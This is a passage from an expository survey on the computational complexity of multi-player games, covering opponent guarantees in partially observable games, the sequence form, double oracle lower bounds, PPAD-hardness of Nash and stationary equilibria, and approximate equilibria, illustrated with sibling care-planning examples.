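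The proof for two players can be adapted to games given as tables, though this is a derivation and not a published theorem. Red sees a random cell of a $2^k$ by $2^k$ grid and names a tile. Blue sees nothing and names two neighboring cells and a forbidden pair of tiles for them, accusing red of breaking that rule. Red gets 3 in every play, but loses $2\cdot 4^k$ if the accusation includes red's cell with the tile red named.

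With sixteen cells, the penalty is 32. If red answers from a valid tiling, blue can be right about at most one of the two tiles. Red then has that cell with probability 1/16, so its expected payoff is at least 3 − 32/16 = 1. If red's tiling breaks a rule, blue can name the two cells that break it and be right about both, so red's expected payoff falls to 3 − 64/16 = −1. Red can therefore guarantee a positive payoff exactly when a valid tiling exists. Blue names its cells bit by bit while red's cell is revealed, so the state only has to record how the three cells compare so far.

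The problem is in NEXP because a machine can guess red's policy and compute blue's best response in exponential time. Li and colleagues' proof for one player against a team also relies only on comparing cells, so the same method works in that case. The two cases that Goldsmith and Mundhenk left open are therefore NEXP-complete and NEXP<sup>NP</sup>-complete.

### Opponents who also want to do well

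A guarantee against every policy must hold even against opponents who would hurt themselves to hurt red. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, proposed a weaker requirement. Red must do well against every blue policy that gives all of blue's agents a positive expected reward, and it must be possible for red to do well at all. Allen proved that this problem is NEXP<sup>NP</sup>-complete for teams of any size, including one player against one.

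For blue teams of two or more, hardness follows from the results above. If the game gives blue a fixed amount of reward whatever happens, every blue policy earns a positive reward, and the weaker requirement is the same as the original.

For a single opponent, however, Allen's proof has a gap. In each of two rounds, each player names a tile for a random cell. Both get 1 if their answers are consistent in the first round, and both lose 1 if they are inconsistent in the second. On an $N$ by $N$ grid, red also loses $N^4$ if a tile in the last row of one player's tiling matches the other player's tile at the top of the same column. Allen argues that blue can expect a positive reward only by answering from valid tilings. But most random pairs of cells are neither equal nor adjacent, and for these pairs any answers count as consistent.

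On a 4 by 4 grid, suppose both players use the same valid tiling in the first round. In the second round, blue replaces its first row with a copy of red's last row, even if no valid tiling starts that way. This makes the answers inconsistent for at most 14 of the 256 pairs of cells, so blue still expects more than 0.94. Red expects to lose 256 × 4/256 = 4 from the matches, so its total is about −3. Blue can do this whatever tiling red uses, so red has no guarantee even when the tiling problem's answer is "yes".

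A different argument shows that the problem with a single opponent is in NEXP. After guessing red's policies, a machine can work backward through the opponent's possible histories and list every combination of payoffs the opponent could produce. If the tables contain fractions, all these payoffs are multiples of one fraction whose denominator has polynomially many digits, so the list has at most exponentially many entries. Allen's theorem could therefore hold for a single opponent only if NEXP<sup>NP</sup> equaled NEXP.

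### Randomized strategies and the sequence form

A deterministic policy can guarantee much less than a randomized one. In matching pennies, red and blue each choose heads or tails, and red wins 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Any fixed choice guarantees red only 0, because blue might choose the opposite. Tossing a fair coin guarantees red an expected payoff of 1/2.

One way to find the best randomized strategy is to give each deterministic policy a probability. In the five-step game with two actions and two observations, this requires about 2.1 billion probabilities per player. In the 1990s, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel developed a much smaller description called the sequence form, which gives a weight to each sequence of a player's own moves. Each player in this game has only 683 sequences, counting the same moves after different observations as different sequences.

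Suppose the sister asks the care agency for more hours with probability 0.6 and, if it refuses, insists with probability 0.5. The sequence "ask, then insist" has weight 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and so does "ask, then give up". The weights leave out the probability that the agency refuses, because that isn't her choice. If $x(\sigma)$ is the weight of a sequence $\sigma$, the empty sequence has weight 1, and whenever the player has to choose after $\sigma$,

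$$\sum_a x(\sigma a)=x(\sigma).$$

Here the two weights of 0.3 add up to the 0.6 for asking. If $y(\tau)$ is the weight of the opponent's sequence $\tau$, red's expected payoff is

$$\sum_{\sigma,\tau} x(\sigma)\,A(\sigma,\tau)\,y(\tau),$$

where $A(\sigma,\tau)$ adds up red's payoffs at the endings these sequences lead to, each multiplied by the probability of the chance events on the way. For a fixed $x$, this is linear in $y$.

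Red wants to maximize the minimum that blue can hold it to. For each situation $I$ in which blue has to act, let $q_I$ be the amount red secures from there on, already weighted by the probability of getting there. Blue can choose any action $a$, so

$$q_I\le\sum_\sigma x(\sigma)\,A(\sigma,\tau_I a)+\sum_{I'}q_{I'}\quad\text{for every } a,$$

where $\tau_I$ is the sequence of moves blue has made before $I$, and the last sum covers the situations blue might face next. If blue has one starting situation, red maximizes $q$ there. All the constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, and a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

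The method requires perfect recall: players must remember everything they have seen and done. Each situation a player faces then follows exactly one sequence of that player's own moves. A team treated as a single player lacks perfect recall. When the brother decides on Sunday whether to call the agency, he may not know whether his sister called on Friday, so the same situation can follow either of two sequences of the team's moves.

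If the game is given as tables and has a polynomial horizon, its tree is at most exponentially large. A computer can write out the tree and solve the linear program, which puts the problem in EXP.

The matching lower bound comes from *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995), which studies games run by a referee. One player claims that the answer to a question is "yes" and the other that it is "no". The referee exchanges private messages with each player and decides who wins, all in polynomial time. According to the survey *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998), such games can decide exactly the problems in EXP if both players have perfect recall. Computing what a player can guarantee therefore takes exponential time in the worst case. This lower bound is for games described by a referee's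 program, which can have exponentially many internal states. It doesn't automatically apply to games given as tables, although the upper bound covers both.

### Why opponents can be easier than teammates

If EXP differs from NEXP, as theorists believe, computing a guarantee against one opponent is easier than finding the best joint policy for two teammates. Randomization does not explain the difference. The teammates' problem is NEXP-complete whether or not they can randomize, because some deterministic joint policy is always at least as good as any random mixture.

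The two problems have the same payoff formula. With an opponent, red maximizes over $x$ while blue minimizes over $y$, and the linear program replaces blue's choice with constraints. With a teammate, the planner has to maximize over $x$ and $y$ together. The payoff multiplies these two sets of unknown weights, so the problem is no longer linear. The extra difficulty comes from coordinating teammates who have different private information.

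For games described by rules or by a referee's program, Li and colleagues' results and those in Feigenbaum's survey give the following picture:

| Who wants the guarantee, and against whom | Deterministic policies | Randomized strategies |
|---|---|---|
| One player against one opponent | NEXP-complete | EXP |
| A team against one opponent | NEXP-complete | NEXP |
| One player against a team | NEXP<sup>NP</sup>-complete | coNEXP |
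| A team against a team | NEXP<sup>NP</sup>-complete | Upper and lower bounds nearly match |

The class coNEXP contains the problems whose "no" answers have exponentially long certificates. It appears here because, by the minimax theorem, a player fails to guarantee a given payoff with randomized strategies exactly when the opposing team has a randomized strategy that keeps the player below it. That strategy is the certificate. The theorem does not hold for deterministic policies, where it matters who commits first. This is also why the problem with a single opponent is no easier than the problem with a teammate if red's policy must be deterministic.

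The results for randomized strategies assume that teammates can choose their plans together at random before the game. If teammates must randomize independently, a game between two teams may have no Nash equilibrium. For games given as trees, *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that deciding whether even an approximate equilibrium exists is complete for NP with an NP oracle.

Accepting an approximate answer makes some games easier to solve, but not others. Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that referee games with polynomially many rounds still capture EXP when the referee only has to distinguish a winning probability of at least 2/3 from one of at most 1/3. With a single round, they capture only PSPACE. Approximation is easier still when both players act once and a circuit computes the payoff from their two choices. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* notes that the exact value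 is EXP-hard to compute, but gives a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that finds nearly optimal strategies with the help of an NP oracle. Each player in these one-shot games can do almost as well as possible by randomizing over polynomially many choices, each with a short description, whereas even one deterministic policy for a long game can be exponentially long.

### The double oracle algorithm

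Game trees are often too large to write out, so the double oracle algorithm keeps a short list of policies for each player. In each round, it finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to these lists, then adds each player's best response from among all possible policies. It stops when neither player can gain more than a chosen $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Researchers have used versions of this method for StarCraft and a variant of Stratego, where it typically finds strong strategies within tens or hundreds of rounds.

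Zhang and Sandholm (2024) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that the double oracle algorithm can take exponentially many rounds. One of their games is a longer version of matching pennies, in which one player chooses a string of $k$ bits and the other tries to guess it. Any exact equilibrium mixes exponentially many strings, so the algorithm needs exponentially many rounds to find one. But the algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so this example is not very worrying in practice.

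Another of their games remains slow to solve even if an approximate solution is enough. Each player names a number from 0 to $2^k-1$, one bit at a time, without seeing the other's bits. The player with the larger number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. Both players should name $2^k-1$. But if $M$ is the largest number on the lists so far, the best response is never more than $M+1$. Any larger number would also beat everything on the opponent's list, but it would never win by exactly one.

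The largest number on the lists can therefore rise by only one per round. With $k=20$ and randomly chosen starting numbers, reaching the top takes more than 349,000 rounds on average. The game needs only a few states for each bit. They record whether the players are tied so far or, if not, who is ahead and whether the final difference could still be one.

In that game, every round has a unique equilibrium and unique best responses, so changing how the algorithm breaks ties would not speed it up. Zhang and Sandholm also found slow examples in which both players see the full state, including one given as a tree, but for these they assume the algorithm breaks ties in the worst possible way. Their results do not show that the games themselves are hard to solve. Other researchers have combined double oracle with the sequence form, and that version finishes in a number of rounds polynomial in the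 size of the tree. For a game given as tables, the number of rounds can still be exponential.

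## Finding a Nash equilibrium exactly

A linear program can solve a two-player zero-sum game because the planner knows that the opponent wants to minimize the player's payoff. In a general-sum game, each player cares about their own payoff, so the planner has to find a rule for each player that is a best response to the other players' rules. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has such a set of rules, called a Nash equilibrium, if players may randomize, but his proof does not give a fast way to find one. The complexity class PPAD is used to describe how hard this search is.

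### The end-of-the-line problem

Papadimitriou defined PPAD in 1994 through End of the Line, a problem about a huge graph. Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021) state it as follows in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*. The points of the graph are all strings of $n$ bits. For each point, a circuit $S$ computes a candidate next point and a circuit $P$ computes a candidate previous one. An arrow leads from $u$ to $v$ if $S(u)=v$ and $P(v)=u$. Each point therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of lines, loops and isolated points. The string of all zeros has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a line. The task is to find any other point where a line starts or ends.

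With three bits, for example, the graph might contain the lines 000 → 101 → 011 and 110 → 001, with the other three points in a loop. The correct answers are then 011, 110 and 001.

An answer always exists, because every line has two ends and the problem gives only one of them. Following the line from the string of zeros eventually leads to an answer, but with 100 bits the line could have about $10^{30}$ points. PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to this one.

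The difficulty depends on accepting any end. Finding the far end of the particular line that starts at the string of zeros is PSPACE-complete.

### Why PPAD problems are unlikely to be NP-hard

Suppose an efficient algorithm could convert any logical formula into an end-of-the-line problem, so that any solution would reveal whether the formula can be made true. If the formula can't be made true, the solution would be a short proof of that, because anyone could repeat the conversion, check the solution with a few runs of the circuits, and read off the "no". Every "no" answer to an NP problem would then have a short certificate, so NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Theorists doubt this as much as they doubt that an efficient algorithm can decide whether any given formula can be made true.

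The argument works for any search problem that always has a solution and whose solutions are short and easy to check. It doesn't show that PPAD problems are easy. Theorists expect to prove at most that a search problem is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

Nobody has proved that any PPAD problem lacks a polynomial-time algorithm. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, because if P equaled NP, a computer could find an end of a line in polynomial time by answering NP questions that each fix one bit of the answer. Cryptography provides some evidence that some PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, since this follows if learning with errors, a problem behind many encryption schemes, is hard enough.

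### From equilibria to lines, and back

The simplest general-sum games are one-shot games, in which each player acts once and a table lists everyone's payoffs. Finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits the result for three or more players to Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and the later two-player result to Chen, Deng and Teng.

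To place the search in PPAD, theorists use a function that Nash introduced. It takes everyone's current probabilities and shifts them toward actions that would do better. If player $i$ plays action $a$ with probability $\pi_i(a)$, and would gain $g_i(a)$ by switching to it entirely (or $g_i(a)=0$ if this would not help), the new probability is

$$\frac{\pi_i(a)+g_i(a)}{1+\sum_b g_i(b)}.$$

In the phone-call game, suppose each sibling calls with probability 0.5. The sister gets 0.8 if she calls and 0.5 on average if she doesn't, so she expects 0.65 and would gain 0.15 by calling for certain. The function raises her probability of calling to 0.65/1.15, or about 0.57. The probabilities stay the same exactly when nobody can gain, so the fixed points of the function are the equilibria. The function is continuous, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem.

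Searching for a fixed point is like searching for the end of a line. A planner can divide the space of all probabilities into tiny cells and label each corner by the direction in which the function moves it. Certain combinations of labels count as doors between neighboring cells. No cell has more than two doors, so the cells with doors form lines and loops. A line that starts at a known place on the boundary must end in a cell that contains an approximate fixed point.

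To prove PPAD-hardness, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou made games do arithmetic, with players' probabilities as the numbers. A simplified version of one of their building blocks makes player Y copy the probability of player X. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and a third player W goes between them:

- W gets 1 for choosing 1 if X chose 1, and 1 for choosing 0 if Y chose 1.
- Y gets 1 for making the same choice as W.

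If Y chose 1 less often than X, W would always choose 1, and so would Y, which is a contradiction. If Y chose 1 more often than X, W would always choose 0 and Y would never choose 1, which is also a contradiction. In equilibrium, Y must therefore choose 1 as often as X. With different payoffs for W, Y's probability of choosing 1 equals half of X's, or the sum of two players' probabilities up to a maximum of 1.

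Connecting such blocks can produce any arithmetic circuit, including one whose outputs feed back into its inputs. If a block computes $1-x$ and its output is also its input, the only consistent value is 1/2. In general, finding consistent values for a circuit with loops means finding a fixed point, which is as hard as finding the end of a line. The rest of the proof reduces the number of players by having each of a few players choose for many. Bilò and Mavronicolas proved that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in symmetric two-player games where every payoff is 0 or 1, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) mention in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*.

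### What "exact" means with three players

With two players, a computer can write down an exact equilibrium. Once the planner knows which actions each player uses, the probabilities follow from linear conditions. If the payoffs are fractions of reasonable length, the probabilities are too. In the phone-call game, when the brother calls with probability 0.8, the sister gets 0.8 either way, so she is indifferent.

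With a third sibling, the conditions are no longer linear. Let $r$ be the probability that a sibling doesn't call. If all three use the same $r$, each is indifferent when $1-r^2=0.8$, so $r=\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.447. This number is irrational, so a computer can't write it as a fraction. This game also has simpler equilibria, in which only one sibling calls, but Nash described a three-player poker game whose only equilibrium contains irrational numbers.

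For three or more players, the PPAD results therefore concern ε-equilibria, where ε is part of the input. Since ε can have as many digits as the rest of the input, it can be exponentially small. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, but the probabilities may still be far from those of any exact equilibrium. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that computing probabilities close to an exact equilibrium is complete for FIXP, a class that may be harder than PPAD.

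### Finding a good equilibrium

Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives a player at least a given payoff. The argument against NP-hardness does not apply to this problem, because such an equilibrium may not exist.

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, used a single type of game to prove this for many properties at once, including a high total payoff. The game starts from a logical formula with $n$ variables. Two players each secretly pick one of three kinds of action:

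- **A literal**, such as "$x$" or "not $x$". If both players pick literals, each gets 1, or −2 if the literals contradict each other.
- **A challenge**, which names a variable or a clause of the formula. A player who challenges a literal gets 2 if the challenge succeeds and $2-n$ if it fails. It fails if the literal is about the named variable or makes the named clause true. The player who picked the literal gets −2, and so do both players if they both challenge.
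- **Quitting**. If both quit, each gets 0. If only one quits, that player gets 1 and the other gets −2.

Both quitting is always an equilibrium, with a total payoff of 0. If some assignment makes the formula true, there is another equilibrium, in which each player picks one of the assignment's $n$ true literals at random. Both players then get 1. Challenging a variable gives an average of

$$\Bigl(1-\frac1n\Bigr)\cdot 2+\frac1n\,(2-n)=1,$$

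so nobody gains by it. Challenging a clause gives at most 1, because every clause contains at least one of the true literals.

Conversely, suppose the players are in an equilibrium where they don't both quit. If they ever challenged or contradicted each other, at least one would expect a lower payoff than from quitting, so both must pick literals that never conflict. They must also pick each variable with probability $1/n$ to prevent challenges to variables, and include a true literal in every clause to prevent challenges to clauses. Their literals therefore describe an assignment that makes the formula true.

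The best equilibrium has a total payoff of 2 if the formula can be made true and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that guaranteed even a tenth of the best total would therefore solve an NP-complete problem. Finding an arbitrary equilibrium of this game is trivial, since it is an equilibrium for both players to quit.

### Assistance games with two humans

PPAD-hardness carries over to assistance games with two humans. If each human has only one possible type, the game lasts one step, and the assistant has only one action, then the humans are playing an ordinary two-player game, which can have any payoffs. The general problem, which allows private types and an assistant with more than one action, includes this case, so it is at least as hard.

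However, the hardness comes from the humans' effects on each other. If they can only send messages to the assistant, which then acts, and the messages don't directly affect payoffs, an equilibrium is easy to find. Each human sends the same message whatever they know, and the assistant ignores the messages and takes the action with the highest expected welfare under the prior. No human can change the outcome by sending a different message, and the assistant learns nothing that would justify a different action.

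This equilibrium may be poor, since the assistant learns nothing about what anyone wants. Finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard even with one human, because it includes the problem of choosing which types should share a signal, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved NP-hard.

Finding an equilibrium remains in PPAD when players have private types, provided the input lists all types and payoffs. Daskalakis, Fabrikant and Papadimitriou showed in 2006 that the search reduces to the two-player case even for games given as whole trees, and a one-step game with types is a small tree. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether a *deterministic* Bayes–Nash equilibrium exists is NP-hard.

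A game tree can be hard to solve only if it contains hidden information or simultaneous moves, because otherwise a planner can work backward from the end. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) points out that two steps are enough for PPAD-hardness if the second player doesn't see the first player's move, since this is a one-shot game played in sequence.

### When everyone sees the state

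In a stochastic game, players act over many steps and everyone sees the current state. Suppose the brother and sister take turns managing their father's care. Each week, whoever is in charge decides whether to keep the job or hand it over for the following week. Their payoffs for the week are:

| In charge | Decision | Sister's payoff | Brother's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | Keep | 1 | 0 |
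| Sister | Hand over | 0 | 3 |
| Brother | Keep | 3 | 1 |
| Brother | Hand over | 0 | 0 |

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman used these payoffs in a 2005 example, with a discount factor of 0.75. If the game lasts a known number of weeks, a planner can work backward. In the last week, both siblings would keep the job. With two weeks left, the sister gets 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 by keeping it and 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 by handing it over, so she hands it over. Continuing in this way gives the following decisions:

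| Weeks left | Sister, if in charge | Brother, if in charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | Hand over | Keep |
| 3 | Hand over | Hand over |
| 4 | Keep | Hand over |
| 5 | Keep | Keep |

Each step is easy because the planner already has the value of each outcome. But the decisions never converge, no matter how long the game is.

A stationary rule depends only on the current state, so each sibling has to behave the same way every week. If the brother always keeps the job, the sister should hand it over. If she hands it over, he should hand it back, since he earns 3 whenever she hands it over again. If he hands it back, she should keep it, and if she keeps it, he should keep it too. These best responses form a cycle, so no pair of deterministic stationary rules is an equilibrium.

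In the only stationary equilibrium, both siblings randomize. The brother will randomize only if handing over the job is worth as much to him as keeping it forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. This requires the sister to hand over with probability 2/3. By the same reasoning, the brother hands over with probability 5/12.

Working backward can't find these probabilities because the future is not fixed in advance. If $\pi$ is a joint stationary policy, player $i$'s values satisfy

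$$V_i=r_i^{\pi}+\gamma P^{\pi}V_i,$$

where $r_i^{\pi}$ and $P^{\pi}$ are the rewards and transition probabilities under $\pi$. With a finite horizon, the $V_i$ on the right belongs to the following step and is already known. For a stationary policy, it is the same unknown as on the left, and the equation multiplies it by the unknown policy. The planner has to find a policy that is a best response to the values it creates, which is again a fixed-point problem.

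Deng, Mguni and colleagues proved that this problem is PPAD-complete. The equilibrium they consider, called a Markov perfect equilibrium, is a set of stationary rules from which no player can gain by deviating, whatever the current state. PPAD-hardness follows because a game with one state and no future is a one-shot game. They proved that the problem is in PPAD by extending Nash's function to give each player a separate set of probabilities in every state. They showed that a small change in the probabilities changes the function's output by a limited amount, and that an approximate fixed point is an approximate equilibrium. The function uses only one probability for each combination of player, state and action, although the number of deterministic policies is exponential in the number of states.

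Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* that stationary equilibria remain PPAD-hard to find when only one player acts in each state. The one-state argument doesn't apply here, because only one player would make decisions in a one-state game of this kind. The problem is PPAD-hard even if each player controls just one state and receives rewards in at most four states. If each player instead receives rewards only in the one state they control, and all of a player's rewards have the same sign, a deterministic stationary equilibrium exists and can be found in polynomial time.

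### Stationary coarse correlated equilibria

In one-shot games, planners can often avoid PPAD-hardness by using a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). This is a probability distribution over joint actions where no player can gain by choosing a fixed action before the draw. If the siblings toss a coin to decide who phones the care agency, each has an expected payoff of 0.9. Always calling would give 0.8 and never calling would give 0.5, so the coin toss is a CCE.

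A computer can find a CCE by linear programming. If $x(a)$ is the probability of the joint action $a$, the conditions for player $i$ are

$$\sum_a x(a)\,\bigl[u_i(a)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\bigr]\ge 0\quad\text{for every action }a_i'.$$

In a Nash equilibrium, $x(a)$ would have to be a product of the players' separate probabilities, which would make the conditions nonlinear.

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that this advantage disappears if the policy has to be stationary. Finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard even when there are two players who take turns and the discount factor is 1/2. When only one player acts in each state, there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, so a CCE is the same as a Nash equilibrium. Both siblings' decisions in the care example have this form.

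Their proof encodes arithmetic in the game, much like the proof for one-shot games. Each state has two actions, and the probability of playing one of them represents a number. Small groups of states act as gates, and transitions between the groups connect the gates. Such a game is easier to build if a different player controls each state. With only two players, the rewards that one gate needs might interfere with another gate, so Daskalakis and colleagues first convert the circuit into one where this can't happen.

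The result holds for some constant error if no player may gain more than that error by changing strategy, from any state. If the limit applies only to the average over starting states, the original proof required the allowed error to shrink as the number of states grows. Proving the result for a constant error required the PCP for PPAD conjecture, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015). The conjecture states that PPAD-hardness remains even if a small fraction of a circuit's gates may fail.

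In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of this conjecture in a large release of mathematical manuscripts. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on Fortnow's website, includes the proof under the title "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". If the proof is correct, the constant-error result for stationary CCEs no longer depends on an assumption.

Dropping stationarity makes the problem tractable again, because a planner can work backward and solve one linear program for each state and step. If the game never ends, discounting lets the planner cut it off after enough steps, as in a team game. Daskalakis and colleagues also gave an algorithm that lets players who don't know the game's rules learn such a policy from a polynomial number of trials, if they share a source of randomness.

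With a fixed number of players, the results for games with a visible state are:

| Type of equilibrium | Finite horizon, rules may change each step | Infinite horizon with discounting, stationary rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, players act at the same time | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Nash, one player acts in each state | Polynomial time | PPAD-complete |
| CCE, players act at the same time | Polynomial time | PPAD-complete |

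The entry for stationary CCEs combines a proof of PPAD-hardness by Daskalakis and colleagues with membership in PPAD, which holds because every stationary Nash equilibrium is also a stationary CCE.

OpenAI's October release also includes faster algorithms for zero-sum turn-based stochastic games. They run in quasipolynomial time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. They do not apply to the general-sum games in the table.

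### The best equilibrium with private observations

If players have private observations, finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is at least as hard as finding the best joint policy for a team. Any two-agent Dec-POMDP becomes a POSG if each agent receives the shared reward as its own payoff. The best joint policy is an equilibrium of this game, because neither agent can increase its own payoff without increasing the team's reward, which is already at its maximum. The game therefore has an equilibrium with a total payoff of at least $2K$ exactly when the team can achieve an expected reward of at least $K$. Since the team's problem is NEXP-complete, deciding whether a POSG has an equilibrium with at least a given total payoff is NEXP-hard.

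For two players and a polynomial horizon, the problem is also in NEXP, although this is a derivation and not a published theorem. A machine can guess which sequences of moves each player uses with positive probability. Using the sequence form, it can then check for a suitable equilibrium with a linear program of exponential size. This works because each player's equilibrium payoff is linear once those sequences are fixed. With three players, the conditions are no longer linear.

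### Any equilibrium of a team game

Finding *some* equilibrium of a team game takes only exponential time. The planner starts with any deterministic joint policy and improves it one agent at a time:

1. Hold every agent's policy fixed except one. That agent now faces a POMDP, in which the hidden state includes what the others have seen.
2. Compute that agent's best deterministic response, which takes at most exponential time.
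3. Switch to the response if it increases the team's expected reward.
4. Repeat with the next agent, and stop when no agent can improve the result.

When the process stops, no agent can gain by deviating alone, so the joint policy is an equilibrium. Randomizing would not help a deviating agent either, because a random policy is an average of deterministic ones.

The process ends after at most exponentially many switches, even though the number of joint policies is doubly exponential, because the team's expected reward increases with every switch and can take only exponentially many values. If $d$ is a common denominator of all the numbers in the tables, the value of every deterministic joint policy over $T$ steps is a multiple of $1/d^{2T+1}$, since each step multiplies by one transition probability and one observation probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, there are at most $T d^{2T+1}+1$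 possible values.

The ten-step game from earlier has two actions and two observations per agent. If all probabilities are multiples of 0.1 and rewards are either 0 or 1, the expected reward is a multiple of $10^{-20}$ between 0 and 10, which leaves about $10^{21}$ possible values. The game has $2^{2046}$ joint policies, or about $10^{616}$, so most of them share their value with a vast number of others. The process never visits two policies with the same value, so it can visit at most about $10^{21}$ of them.

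The equilibrium this process finds may be far from the best. Suppose the brother and sister each choose one of two care plans without consulting each other. Each gets 10 if both choose the first plan, 6 if both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently. If the process starts with both on the second plan, it stops there, because neither can improve the result alone.

In a one-shot game without private information, the planner could look for the largest entry in the payoff table. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) notes that this search becomes inefficient as the number of players grows, because the table grows exponentially. A Dec-POMDP has so many possible policies that the same method is impractical even for two agents.

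Unless EXP equals NEXP, finding a team's best joint policy is therefore harder than finding one of its equilibria, so the NEXP and PPAD results should not be ranked against each other. The NEXP-completeness theorem is about finding the best joint policy of a team with private observations. The PPAD results are about finding any equilibrium when players' payoffs differ, with time measured relative to the size of a full payoff table, a whole game tree, or the tables of a game with a visible state.

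### Any equilibrium of a compact general-sum game

Repeated best responses can fail to find an equilibrium when the players' payoffs differ. A switch that helps one player can hurt another, so no common score has to rise, and the process can cycle, as it does with stationary rules in the care example. A deterministic equilibrium may not exist. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-hard in a stochastic game where the players see nothing while they play. Their game can lead to a state where the players face something like rock-paper-scissors forever, so a deterministic equilibrium has to avoid that state.

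A planner who allows randomized strategies can write out the game tree and search it for an equilibrium. If the horizon is polynomial, the tree is at most exponentially large, and finding an equilibrium of a game tree is in PPAD. The problem is therefore in an exponential version of PPAD, whose end-of-the-line graph can have vertices with exponentially long names. Trying every vertex takes doubly exponential time. For two players, an exact equilibrium has at most exponential length and can be checked in exponential time.

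This makes NEXP-hardness unlikely, for the same reason that PPAD problems are unlikely to be NP-hard. If every NEXP problem reduced to finding an arbitrary equilibrium of a two-player game, that equilibrium would be an exponentially long certificate for a "no" answer, so NEXP would equal coNEXP.

For lower bounds, it helps to ask only for the players' payoffs in some equilibrium, since writing down the policies can itself take exponential time. A POMDP is a POSG in which the other players have no choices, so the agent receives the optimal value in every equilibrium. Computing the payoffs of an equilibrium is therefore PSPACE-hard for games given as tables. The problem is also PSPACE-hard for team games, where repeated best responses give an exponential-time upper bound.

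If a circuit describes the payoffs instead, the lower bound rises to exponential time even for one-shot games with two players. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same payoffs, and computing them exactly from a circuit is EXP-hard. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) defines such games for any number of players, with a circuit that reads everyone's actions as bits and outputs each player's payoff. Like the bound for referee games, the EXP-hardness result does not automatically apply to POSGs given as tables, because a circuit can compare long strings of actions that a small set of states can't store.

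Schoenebeck and Vadhan studied circuit games with many players and two actions each. According to *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014), they proved that finding an ε-equilibrium for a constant ε is at least as hard as any problem a randomized computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. They also showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can find one with an oracle for problems whose certificates a randomized computer can check. They left a tighter classification open.

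Their upper bound doesn't extend to long games with few players. When each player has two actions, an equilibrium is a short list of probabilities, one per player, even if the payoff table would be enormous. In a two-player POSG, a policy may need a separate probability for each of exponentially many histories.

For a two-player general-sum POSG given as tables with a polynomial horizon, these arguments place the problem of finding an equilibrium between PSPACE and the exponential version of PPAD. They do not establish whether the problem is complete for either class, or whether an algorithm can always find an equilibrium in singly exponential time, as it can for a team.

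## Finding an approximate equilibrium

The PPAD results above concern equilibria that are exact or have a very small error, but a planner may not need that much precision. If Ben could gain only a fraction of a staple by misreporting his preferences, he probably wouldn't bother, and the planner could treat honest reporting as stable.

To compare errors across games, theorists scale every player's payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. A joint policy $g$ is an ε-equilibrium if

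$$J_i(g_i',g_{-i})\le J_i(g)+\varepsilon$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $g_i'$. Every joint policy is a 1-equilibrium, so the guarantee means little when ε is close to 1.

### What an error means to a person

Suppose the planner divides all utilities in the paperclip game by 90, the most that any batch could be worth to anyone. If Ana and Ben both report truthfully, Ben gets 0.45. He could get about 0.556 by lying, a gain of about 0.106, and Ana can't gain by lying. Honesty is therefore an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.11 but not for ε = 0.1. You can't tell from either value of ε that Ben has a strong reason to lie. Before the division, the three batches are worth 40.5, 49.5 and 50 to him, so lying takes him from his worst outcome to his best, a gain of 9.5.

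The error also applies to the game as a whole. In a 50-step game with equal stakes at each step, ε = 0.1 allows a player to lose up to the value of five steps.

An ε-equilibrium limits only a player's average loss, so it can still include very bad actions. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, a player's policy may include an action that loses the full payoff of 1, as long as they take it at most a tenth of the time. A stricter version, the well-supported equilibrium, requires every action a player uses to have an expected payoff within ε of the best action's.

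Private types raise the same problem. Peng and Rubinstein (2024), in *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*, distinguish between bounding a player's error on average over types and bounding it for every type. If one user in twenty needs a wheelchair-accessible service, a policy can fail those users completely and add only 0.05 to the average error, so only a bound for every type protects them.

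### Large errors are easy to reach

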